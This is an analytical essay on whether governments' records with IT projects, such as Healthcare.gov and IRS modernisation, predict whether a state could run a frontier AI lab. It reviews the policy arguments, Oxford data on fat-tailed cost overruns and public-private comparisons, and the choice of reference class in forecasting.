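# Do government IT records predict whether a state could run a frontier AI lab?

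## Who argues from government IT to AI labs, and what does the argument say?

Government IT delivery means building and running the software a state uses to serve citizens or administer itself, such as the systems that collect taxes, pay benefits and enrol people in health insurance. Some of these projects have failed publicly, late and at great expense. People cite these failures in a newer dispute over whether a state should own or direct the companies that make the most capable AI. Sceptics often argue that a government that struggled to launch an insurance website could hardly run an AI company.

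A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models among the most capable in the world at the time. The American labs discussed most often are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in the private sector. A nationalized developer is a frontier lab that a state owns or directs, whatever its legal form. This definition is broad because people have used "nationalizing AI" to mean anything from taking shares in a company to moving its researchers to a secure government site.

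### How a lab makes a frontier model

Engineers first gather text, computer code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide on the mixture from which the model will learn. The lab then trains the model on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training program feeds it a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of words. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so the lab trains it further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. Staff then test the model's abilities and dangers, for instance by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. Finally, the lab releases it, usually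 through an app or a paid connection for other companies' software, and sometimes by publishing the numbers for anyone to download.

Most of this is expensive because of compute, the processing power needed to train, test and run models. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal describe AI as a stack of four layers, with chips at the bottom, then cloud infrastructure, then data and models, then applications. They note that only a few companies can pay for the cloud layer at the necessary scale. Models also become outdated quickly. A passage that Willison (2026) posted in June describes labs recouping a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink.

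### Why the question is live in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's bans on the military using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as one over whether the developer or the state defines safe use. *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) recounts that after Anthropic refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands, the government labeled the company a "supply-chain risk".

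In June Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would manage it and use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

In a May 31 column for *The New York Times*, Ezra Klein asked for a publicly controlled frontier model and subsidised compute for universities and public agencies. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) summarises the column.

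Interest in public control of AI companies crosses the usual political lines. Huddleston and DeHaven report that President Trump has floated a "partnership" that would give the public stakes in the big AI companies. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* relays remarks by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. He mused that it might be better if building AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, "were a government project". At the end of October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared the technology to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. The Cairo Review article predicts that American labs will stay in private hands under growing state control, with outright seizure as an option in a crisis.

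### The argument from failed systems

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the plainest version of the IT argument in a reply to Klein, *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He grants that government is fairly good at collecting data and at running programmes under well-defined rules, such as sending out Social Security checks, but argues that it cannot produce commercial services efficiently or quickly. His first example is the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, which recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a programming language that has almost disappeared from the private market. His second is Healthcare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, which failed at its launch in 2013 after years of preparation, though a rescue team later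 repaired it. He concludes that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished."

Nighohossian concedes that government does well at running programmes under well-defined rules, yet his examples of failure, collecting income tax and enrolling people in insurance plans, are programmes of that kind. His argument must therefore be that a state that struggles with the easier work of tax software will do worse with AI. That may be right, but it assumes that tax software and model training lie on a single scale of difficulty, and he gives no reason to think so. The two examples also show different problems. The tax agency kept old software for too long, whereas Healthcare.gov was a new system that did not work on the day it opened. A lab that replaces its main product every few months seems more likely to have the second problem than the first.

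Much of his argument would hold even if the government's IT record were excellent. A government lab, he writes, would have to compete for scarce chips and even scarcer engineers with the best-financed companies in history. Legislators would fight to get the data centre into their districts or to keep it out. Politicians would attach more and more conditions, as he thinks they did under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and whoever held power could bias the model toward the newspapers they trusted. He thinks the same problems would arise if the state merely owned the companies, as under Sanders's plan.

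Other opponents of state ownership also argue that government is too slow, but they don't rely on particular projects. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contends that nationalization would replace entrepreneurs' trial and error with review and administrative proceedings. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, says Washington moves "at the pace of an entrenched committee". Huddleston and DeHaven, who work at the libertarian Cato Institute, say little about competence. They worry that a regulator that owns shares in a company may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower their value, and that taking half of a firm's stock without compensation would breach the Constitution. None of these objections depends on inferences from Healthcare.gov.

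The economist Tyler Cowen makes the software record a smaller part of a broader case in his column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" (*The Free Press*, March 15, 2026). As summarized in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he accepts that top-down control built the atomic bomb but argues that the strongest AI models exist because private companies built them, even in China, where the state directs far more of the economy. He adds that top researchers command tens of millions of dollars in pay, that governments have historically failed to scale up advanced software projects, and that a shift to bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies that now drive progress and hand the lead to competitors.

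The point about pay is stronger than the point about software because it includes a mechanism. If the people who know how to do the work leave, the lab stops being a frontier lab, however well the state manages it. The point about software is a generalisation, and its strength depends on which projects count as "advanced". Cowen also has reasons unrelated to competence. In the closing passage of the column, which he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*, he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". In another post that month on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), he wrote that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than the government, whichever administration is in power. He also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, as he disclosed in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*.

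### The same website as evidence for the other side

Healthcare.gov also appears in the case for public AI. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, wrote their 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university centre that develops policy proposals. They want the government to build public data centres, train models on its own cloud infrastructure and regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. They call hiring skilled people into government critical to this plan. They write that federal agencies contracted such work out for years, which led to high fees, uneven quality, a loss of in-house ability and "high profile failures like the Affordable Care Act website rollout" (the launch of Healthcare.gov). They argue that a permanent staff who cared about the mission would cost less, build systems in the public interest and be better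 judges of what contractors offer.

Nighohossian and the Vanderbilt authors agree that the launch was a disaster but disagree about why. He treats it as an example of what government does, while they treat it as an example of what happens when government pays others to do its thinking. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the launch alone, because a government ran the project and contractors built much of it. Testing them would require cases where only one of these factors is present, such as public projects with strong in-house teams or private clients who relied just as heavily on consultants.

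Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, thinks healthcare.gov is the wrong thing to compare with AI. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) criticises the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line. Lockwood writes that likening leadership in AI to the rollout of "a generic web service like healthcare.gov" misunderstands how the specialised expertise behind AI differs from general IT. He aims this at people who favour public AI, but it counts just as much against Nighohossian, because a website too unlike an AI lab for its failure to support the case for in-house staff can't be used to predict that a government AI lab would fail either.

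Yet Lockwood ends up close to the sceptics. He calls workforce "the biggest hurdle" and thinks a bigger budget alone will not overcome it. He expects AI talent to keep leaving for industry until government offers competitive total pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He calls the idea of cheaper, mission-driven AI staff "patently absurd", though he says he believes in the mission more than most people in big technology companies do. He also asks whether contracting causes the usual overruns or merely coincides with them, which the Vanderbilt paper leaves open. He admits he is not an expert in AI or policy, and his remarks on pay rest on experience rather than data. Still, he is the only one of these authors to describe working on both sides, and his position shows that someone can reject the analogy with government IT and still be pessimistic about a state-run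 AI lab.

Lockwood proposes a comparison with the supercomputing programmes of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation instead. These have provided national computing infrastructure for decades while relying heavily on outside operators and equipment makers. Their supercomputers sometimes arrive late too. Lockwood attributes this to the risk of building the first of a kind, and such a delay is weaker evidence of bad management than a late website is. The choice of comparison matters even to supporters of public AI. A Brookings article written when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees placed the size of a possible public AI agency between that of OpenAI and that of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which had 6,700 staff and was responsible for Healthcare.gov. It settled on something like the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science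 agency with 3,400 staff.

### National laboratories and national emergencies

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, also look to public science. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the state should take over the companies if investors decide they cannot earn a return, and then split each one in two. The part that develops models would work like the national laboratories, which the federal government owns and funds but contractors mostly run. The part that operates the computers would work like a water or electricity utility. They point out that Congress already oversees a research portfolio of about $200 billion, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

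Schneier and Sanders's plan conflicts with Cowen and Lockwood's on pay. Schneier and Sanders would align salaries with the civil service and let researchers who object go elsewhere, if any private lab could still afford them. The public lab might withstand those departures in their scenario, where the market for AI researchers has collapsed, but in a market like the present one it could lose all its staff. They also want a different kind of lab, one that limits training according to public cost and benefit, and they regard the pursuit of AGI as fanciful and antisocial. Their earlier essay on Schneier on Security, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, described a public option that would set a baseline for private AI to meet or exceed, with the Swiss model Apertus as the pioneer. A public model could set that baseline without being the best in the world.

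Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at an AI lab, wants the opposite of a modest public lab and has almost as low an opinion of government as Nighohossian does. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that he is "under no illusions about the government" and is not confident that a state project would be competent. He still expects one in some form by 2027 or 2028, for security reasons. He argues that once officials believe AI far beyond human ability is close, they will not leave it to start-ups that cannot keep foreign spies out and whose chief executives answer to no chain of command. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the state, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure location.

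He sees a historical pattern in which government starts late and clumsily and then moves very fast. Officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for early work on uranium, after months of waiting, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941 before the full effort began that December. In March 2020 Congress went from near indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income within weeks. If the pattern is real, then the way a state builds a benefits system in an ordinary year is poor evidence about what it can do in an emergency. But he chose these two cases because they fit, and appropriating money is much easier than running a laboratory. He also separates his forecast that a project will happen from any claim that it would work.

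### The argument as four premises

Nighohossian moves from Healthcare.gov to the obsolete government AI in a couple of sentences. With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Governments have a bad record at building and running software.
2. The causes of that record are general to government. They lie in how a state buys, hires, budgets and answers to politicians, so they would affect almost anything it tried to build.
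3. Those causes would bind a nationalized developer.
4. A lab that they bound would fall behind its competitors.

The conclusion needs all four, and each requires different evidence. Showing that the record is bad requires statistics on how many systems were late or over budget, by how much, and whether anyone found them useful. Famous cases are not enough, because newspapers rarely report on systems that work. The statistics also need to be compared with those for private software projects of the same size. If large companies do as badly, the problem lies with large software projects and has little to do with who owns them.

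Claims about causes should be tested against audits and inquiries into particular failures, and ideally against cases in which one government changed its methods and got a different result. Nighohossian and the Vanderbilt authors disagree about causes. A state can stop contracting out much more easily than it can escape a legislature's control over budgets. If that control is what makes projects fail, a new AI agency would be subject to it from the start.

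Whether the same causes would affect an AI lab depends on how its work, staff, machines and legal rules compare with those of an IT department, and on how the state takes control. A new agency that trains its own model would probably hire and buy under federal rules unless Congress exempted it. But Sanders's press release describes a commission that votes company shares, and mentions no change in who employs the engineers or how the companies buy chips. Nighohossian therefore needs a separate argument for the claim that ownership brings the same problems as building from scratch. The most direct evidence comes from public bodies that have already done similar work, including the national laboratories and the Swiss team behind Apertus.

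The step about falling behind depends on how fast the field moves and what the lab is for. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leaders, so a delay that would hardly matter in a tax system could make an AI lab lose its lead. That would be failure for Klein's frontier-level model, but a lag of some months might be tolerable for a public option that sets a baseline. Aschenbrenner's merged national project would have only foreign rivals, but he thinks a lead of months could decide a war.

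## How bad is the government IT record, and is it worse than that of private firms?

For years the most quoted numbers on failed software came from the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its Chaos Report sorts projects into successful, challenged and failed, and in the editions from 2002 to 2010 no more than 37% counted as successful. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) lists objections published by other researchers, who say that Standish's sample leaned towards failures, its data collection was opaque and its categories were biased. Standish's average overruns also cover only the projects that overran, which raises the figure. Academic surveys found smaller overruns. A review of ten of them put the average cost overrun at about a third, and a poll of 412 project managers suggested that two projects in three would miss their targets by only about 7%, though the managers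 were assessing their own projects.

Better numbers now come mostly from an Oxford group around Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go wrong, and his colleague Alexander Budzier. The group has extended the same collection of projects over the years, so agreement among its papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

### The typical project and the rare disaster

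*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers only the public sector. Its 1,355 projects come from freedom-of-information requests to 26 US federal departments, reports by government auditors in several countries, and documents that public bodies supplied. The projects averaged 35 months and $130 million, which the abstract gives as actual spending and the main text as the initial budget. The typical project kept to its budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of projects overran by more than 25%, and the median overrun among those was 130%. If the results had followed a bell curve, fewer than 1% of projects would have been that far off plan.

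The claim that public IT projects "on average, do not go over budget at all" rests on a median overrun of zero. A median doesn't show how bad the worst cases are, because a project that overspends by a billion dollars counts the same as one that overspends by a thousand. The same paper's outcome shares are harder to use. They give a new project a 31% chance of turning out normal, a 28% chance of overrunning and a 51% chance of ending up "starved", which means losing about three quarters of its budget. These add up to 110%, even if the 18% of extreme cases are all included in the 28%. The starved share covers only the previous four years, which may explain the excess. That share is also hard to reconcile with *Double Whammy*, where only 6% of projects finished more than 30% under budget.

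The public projects probably come from a sample that Flyvbjerg and Budzier had already described in the *Harvard Business Review*. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) examined 1,471 projects, of which 92%, or almost exactly 1,355, were public. The mean overrun was 27%. One project in six was a "black swan", with an average cost overrun of 200% and a delay of almost 70%.

According to *Double Whammy*, 1,180 of these projects came from US agencies' budget filings, 149 from audit reports and 142 from private organisations. The average project cost $167 million but the median only $5.8 million, so a few very large projects account for much of the money. The researchers also treated a federal project as finished once it had spent 90% of its budget, so they could have missed problems that arose at the end, when teams connect the parts and switch the system on.

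*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, split about evenly between companies and 104 US government agencies. It had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. On average, these projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, but the median project cost exactly what was estimated. Underruns were about as common as overruns, and the size of overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years.

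*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares IT with 22 other kinds of project, from roads to the Olympic Games. It covers 11,011 projects, of which 5,360 are IT. IT projects ran 73% over budget on average, close to hydroelectric dams at 75% and well below nuclear power stations at 120%. Only 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, against 55% of nuclear power stations and 76% of Olympic Games.

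IT projects that go badly wrong have unusually large overruns. Aaron Percival, who writes a newsletter about government transformation, reports from the group's 2025 paper that IT projects more than 50% over budget had an average overrun of 453%. If 18% of projects cost about five and a half times their estimates, and the average overrun across all projects was 73%, the other 82% must have come in about 12% under their estimates on average. Most IT projects in these data therefore did well on cost, and a minority overran by enough to make the average high.

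### What a fat tail does to an average

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve. The Oxford researchers describe the upper end of IT overruns with a Pareto curve:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m

Here X is a project's final cost divided by its estimate, and m is the smallest overrun that counts as part of the tail. The parameter α sets how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger, and a lower α means a fatter tail.

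If m is 2, the tail consists of projects that cost at least twice their estimates. When α is 1, half of these cost two to four times the estimate, a quarter cost four to eight times, an eighth cost eight to sixteen times, and so on. The mean, as a multiple of the estimate, is the sum of each band's share of projects multiplied by its average cost. The first band adds at least ½ × 2 = 1 and the second at least ¼ × 4 = 1. Every later band also adds at least 1, so the sum grows without limit and there is no finite mean. Each band adds more than the one before if α is below 1, but if α is above 1 the contributions shrink and the mean is αm/(α − 1).

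| α | Tail projects above 4 times the estimate | Above 16 times | Above 64 times | Mean of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4 times the estimate |
| 1.3 | 41% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 8.7 times the estimate |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | none |
| 0.92 | 53% | 14.8% | 4.1% | none |

A finite list of projects still has an average, but when α is 1 or less, that average depends mostly on the worst project that happened to get onto the list. More data will not steady it. The average tends to rise as the list grows, because a longer list will probably include a worse disaster. With α at 1 and m at 2, one tail project in 100 costs more than 200 times its estimate, and one in 10,000 costs more than 20,000 times its estimate.

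*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and three co-authors, reports that IT is the only one of 23 project types with an α of 1 or less. Percival gives the value as 0.92. Earlier estimates from the group were higher. A rough fit in *Double Whammy* gave 2.1, and the 2022 study gives 1.3 in the notation used here (it prints 2.3, the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher). At 1.3 the mean exists but the variance is infinite. The 2022 study found a tail too fat to have a mean only when the cut-off was moved to between about 7 and 19 times the estimate.

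The number of IT projects hardly changed between the 2022 and 2025 papers, so the drop from 1.3 to 0.92 probably owes more to how the researchers fitted the curve than to new evidence. Real overruns are also limited, because somebody eventually cancels the project or runs out of money. The claim that IT has no average overrun is therefore weaker than the claim that its averages are unreliable, which also holds at 1.3. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of distributions with no finite average, uses cautious wording, listing IT with deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics as cases where the tail "can" have an α of 1 or less.

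This matters to anyone who uses a government's average overrun to forecast its next project. Going by the median, the project would probably finish near its budget, but the tail implies roughly a one-in-six chance that it goes badly wrong, with little guidance on how badly. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) examines the habit of seeing a project as one of a kind, and a manager who sees a project that way may not look at either figure.

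### Public projects against private ones

Defenders of government could cite Ben Rossi's *Private sector IT projects just as bad as in public sector*, which reports on the 2011 study. (Rossi mistakenly gives the size of the largest project, $33 billion, as the average.) The study did find "little difference" between the public agencies and the rest of its sample, but it included only about 120 to 140 private projects. If one in six was a black swan, there were about 20 private disasters, too few to reveal a moderate difference between the sectors, given how much the size of a disaster varies.

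In a larger version of the database, however, public projects did worse than private ones. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, written with the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, covers more than 6,000 projects completed between 2001 and 2017. More than 80% of the public projects ran late, compared with about half of the private ones. Nearly half of the public projects went over budget, compared with about a third of the private ones, and the average public overrun was nearly three times as high. Fourteen percent of public projects cost at least twice their budgets, compared with 7% of private ones.

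The "nearly three times" figure appears to come from the 2022 study. On average, public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates and private projects 1.4 times, so the overruns were 110% and 40%, a ratio of 2.75. The medians are much closer, at 1.0 times the estimate for public projects and 0.9 for private ones.

The ratio of public to private overruns deserves little weight because one small project can change it substantially. The largest overrun in the 2022 data was on a private project to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That project, one of 1,748 private ones, accounts for about 16 of the 40 percentage points in the average private overrun. Without it, the private average falls to roughly 24%, and the public average is more than four times as large. A second private project like it would have pushed the ratio down towards two.

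Counts of large overruns are more reliable than average overruns, because no single project can change them much. In McKinsey's figures, a public IT project is about twice as likely as a private one to double its budget. But public projects were also longer, averaging 3.9 years against 2.4 for private ones, and larger, with a median estimated cost of $1.7 million against $0.4 million in the 2022 data. McKinsey found that among public projects, longer plans go with much larger overruns, so some of the gap may come from governments taking on longer projects. Firms mostly avoid such projects, so there are few private ones to compare them with. Governments also choose to plan in four-year blocks, so the length of their projects is partly a result of how they manage them.

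Cancelled projects distort the comparison too. The 2022 study left them out because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. Governments do cancel projects, and *Double Whammy* opens with a British plan to pay benefits by card, which the government abandoned in 1999 after three years and about £1 billion. But McKinsey reports that most companies have procedures for stopping a failing project, while many public bodies have no explicit rule for when to stop funding one. If so, leaving out cancelled projects probably removes a larger share of companies' failures and makes their record look better by comparison. Companies deserve some of that advantage, since stopping early saves money, but the omission also hides what they had already wasted.

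US agencies must file cost figures for large IT investments, and anyone can request them, but companies can choose whether to share theirs. For the 2011 sample, the researchers approached about 200 private organisations and 20 took part. For the 2022 study, they contacted 367 firms and 29 agreed, some of them suppliers who passed on data about their clients. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors expect that organisations which track their projects and share the results manage them better than average. That bias should affect the private half most, because federal agencies could not decline so easily.

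Outsiders usually learn of a private IT failure when it is too big to keep out of the company's accounts. The clothing company Levi Strauss approved a new system with a budget of less than $5 million, had to shut its three US distribution centres for a week when it switched over, and took a $192.5 million charge in 2008. The retailer Kmart started a $1.4 billion modernisation in 2000 and a $600 million supply-chain project soon after, and both contributed to its bankruptcy in 2002. *Double Whammy* also cites a study by Eveleens and Verhoef of a large mobile phone operator's full project portfolio. Across 867 projects, the median came in 38% under budget and the mean 286% over, so this private company's results were skewed in the same way as government's.

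The 2022 study found no significant difference between the tails of the federal and company data. This is compatible with McKinsey's counts, because a tail's α measures how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger, not how many projects enter the tail. McKinsey's figures do suggest a thinner private tail, since 4% of public projects and only 1% of private ones overran by 400%, but the figures are rounded to whole percentages, so it is hard to be sure.

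Flyvbjerg and his 2022 co-authors suggest that links between a project's components cause extreme overruns, regardless of who owns the project. They simulated a project with 300 components. About half had no links to others, while one had 25 links and another had 75. When a randomly chosen component overran, every component connected to it overran by the same amount, and so did the components connected to those. Over 5,000 runs, the distribution of total costs had a tail much like that of real projects. The design helped produce this result, because the researchers put in the two heavily connected components themselves and let one component cost up to about 280 times its estimate. They have not tested the mechanism on actual projects. But if interlocking parts do cause the extreme overruns, a company that builds a large interlocking system runs the same kind of risk as a ministry.

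This evidence supports a weaker form of Nighohossian's first premise. Governments do have a bad record of extreme overruns, and it is probably worse than that of private firms. Government projects are perhaps twice as likely to at least double their budgets. There is weaker support for his second premise, that the causes are peculiar to government, because private firms also have a fat tail of extreme overruns, which politics or procurement law cannot explain.

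### What official reviewers report now

Government audits cover more than a project's final cost, but they give fewer comparable numbers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has kept federal IT on its list of high-risk areas since 2015. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) puts annual federal IT spending at more than $100 billion, about 80% of it for running and maintaining existing systems. GAO writes that new investments "too frequently fail" or run late and over budget, while "contributing little to mission-related outcomes". It blames weak planning, poorly defined requirements and poor oversight. By January 2025, agencies had not carried out 463 of the 1,881 recommendations GAO had made since 2010.

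The phrase "too frequently" doesn't give a rate, and nobody does comparable public audits of private companies' software projects. GAO's evidence is strongest on management. It found that the White House budget office, citing a lack of resources, had stopped holding the IT portfolio reviews that the law requires, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. GAO's *Mission-Critical Information Technology* (2025) covers 16 acquisitions that agencies expect to cost at least $50 billion in total.

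Official figures can also make projects look better than they are by measuring them against revised goals. In a 2026 review of major Homeland Security programmes, not all of them IT, GAO found that 18 of 19 were meeting their latest cost and schedule goals. But 15 of the 19 had revised their original goals, some more than once, and planned costs had risen by $11.4 billion, or 26%. The Oxford group's comparison of project types avoids this problem by using the estimate from the day of the final decision to invest.

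Britain's NISTA, the government body that checks major projects, rated 34 of 189 projects red in its 2025–26 report, with 109 amber and 29 green. Red means that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable", according to the official definition quoted by Highways Magazine. The list includes nuclear power and carbon capture, and the ratings are judgements about projects still under way, so the 18% rated red is not a failure rate for software. The government cut the list to 81 projects in April 2026, so the next ratings will be hard to compare with these.

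Australia publishes ratings for digital projects alone, and they are more positive. In February 2026 the Australian Government reported medium-high or high confidence in 60% of the projects in its two top tiers. The projects with those ratings made up 69.5% of the investment, up from 52.9% a year earlier. These ratings are also forecasts by the government that runs the projects, but they are evidence against treating government IT as having a single record.

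### Cost and time against a plan

Nearly all these statistics compare a project's cost or duration with what someone had promised. The 2022 paper separates process performance (budget and schedule) from product performance (whether the system meets its users' needs), and studies only the first because archives record it objectively.

A project's cost overrun can be a poor measure of how well it was run. Emirates Bank was replacing its core banking system in 2007 when it announced a merger that doubled the size of the job. It finished 7% late and 18% over the initial estimate, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier call a spectacular achievement. A table of cost overruns doesn't distinguish this project from one that went 18% over by wasting money. If an agency loses three quarters of its budget and delivers a fraction of the system, the same table shows an underrun.

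McKinsey reports that IT projects generated 39% less value than predicted, and that only one in 200 met its targets for cost, time and benefits together. But it adds that virtually none of the public projects in its database measured their benefits after completion. The 39% must therefore describe private projects almost entirely, so it can't support McKinsey's statement that the public sector lags on benefits as well. These data are little help in judging whether government systems turned out to be useful. For Healthcare.gov, for example, they would include only the cost and completion date, even though a rescue team repaired the site.

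The datasets also don't record discoveries. The most common projects in the 2022 study were for managing supply chains, company resources and staff records, and each had a business case that set out in advance what it would deliver and at what cost. If a team changed its goal halfway through because an experiment had turned up something better, the project would appear in such data as a departure from its plan, if it appeared at all.

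## When does performance at one task predict performance at another?

The IT argument uses a government's results in one kind of work to forecast its results in another. Forecasters can't observe how a state runs a frontier lab before it tries, so they have to use other cases, and they disagree about which ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the classic advice on using other cases in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot is singular information and the usual sales of novels are distributional information. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

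Planners who judge a project by going through the steps of their own plan find that each step will probably succeed. But a building opens on time only if no delivery runs late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten such independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of happening, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will happen. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take. They called this the external approach, but it is better known by Kahneman's later name, the outside view.

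The details of a case still matter, but only as far as they help people predict. Kahneman and Tversky start from the average of comparable cases and move part of the way towards the forecaster's hunch:

estimate = class average + ρ × (hunch − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between hunches and results, from 0 for worthless hunches to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Given two manuscripts, the publisher can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80% to a rough ρ of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), which lowers the estimate to 8,800. Nobody has a track record of predicting how state AI labs turn out, so ρ is probably low for them and the forecast should stay close to the class average. It therefore depends heavily on which class the forecaster picks.

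### Four classes for one lab

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new one will turn out. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that choosing a reference class involves a trade-off. A publisher forecasting how a new novel will do could look at all hardcover novels, which provide plenty of data but differ widely from one another. The same author's earlier novels are a closer match, but they may not cover the range of possible outcomes.

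Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on how we classify it. An insurer can class the same man as a sixty-year-old, a smoker or a marathon runner, and get a different chance of death each time. Hájek argues that the problem affects frequentism, which defines probability as the share of cases in which something happens, and also its rivals, including the theory that probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers think it affects only frequentism. By Hájek's argument, someone who distrusts statistics and uses judgement instead still faces the problem.

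A state AI lab belongs to at least four classes at once.

| Class | Forecast | Main mismatch with a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Government software | Cost near the plan in the typical case, but roughly a one-in-six chance of going badly wrong | The client usually decides in advance what the system should do |
| Government research laboratory | A long life and useful science, with uncertain results in any one year | Few such laboratories race companies that sell the same product |
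| Large computing facility | A working machine, perhaps a late one | A good machine does not guarantee a good model |
| Nationalized company | A working organisation from the first day, which may then lose staff or speed | Few such companies replaced their main product every few months |

The software forecast comes from a count of thousands of projects, while the others are rougher judgements. That may be one reason people turn to software first, but having plenty of data about a class doesn't make it the right one. The best match also depends on how the state takes control. Sanders's share-voting commission fits the last row much better than the first, whereas a new agency that trained its own model would fit the first three.

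Whether performance at one task predicts performance at another also depends on the quantity being forecast. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost, because overruns reflect how realistic the planning was. Flyvbjerg gave advice on this basis in 2004, when a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power stations, which no country had done on that scale. Flyvbjerg had no data and at first thought he couldn't help. The official proposed using his figures for roads, bridges and railways as a floor, on the assumption that the nuclear work would be riskier. Government software figures could set a similar floor under the cost risk of a state AI lab. They would not help forecast whether its model would be among the best in the world, because nobody recorded a comparable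 measure for a benefits system.

### Is "an AI lab is different" special pleading?

The Swedish story comes from *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the managers of 219 corporate IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Cost overruns rose by about 5 percentage points with each extra point on the scale, or about 45 from the lowest rating to the highest. Of the projects rated ten, 37% went more than 75% over budget.

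The researchers then compared the 59 projects rated seven or higher with 6,219 others. In every case, the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. A manager at one logistics company gave a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package that the company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites, explaining that this was the first installation in the Czech Republic. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this localism bias, the habit of assuming that what is new locally is new everywhere.

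Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conclude that believing a project is unique causes the overruns. They found that complexity, political sensitivity, unknowns and shifting requirements were all associated with higher uniqueness ratings, but that none had a significant effect of its own. A survey like this can't establish causation, because a manager whose project is already in trouble has a good reason to call it unique.

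Their claim that few if any projects are unique is also easier to defend for bank compliance systems than for inventions. When someone at a conference suggested that mobile texting had been a truly new project, others replied that the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine were forerunners. The inventors might have learned from those to expect slow adoption followed by rapid growth. But anything has a precedent if the comparison is loose enough, and the history of the telegraph would have been little help in estimating the project's budget. Kahneman and Tversky were more cautious, and accepted that some forecasts are "essentially unique" because hardly any relevant past cases exist. One of their examples was the date of a cure for leukaemia.

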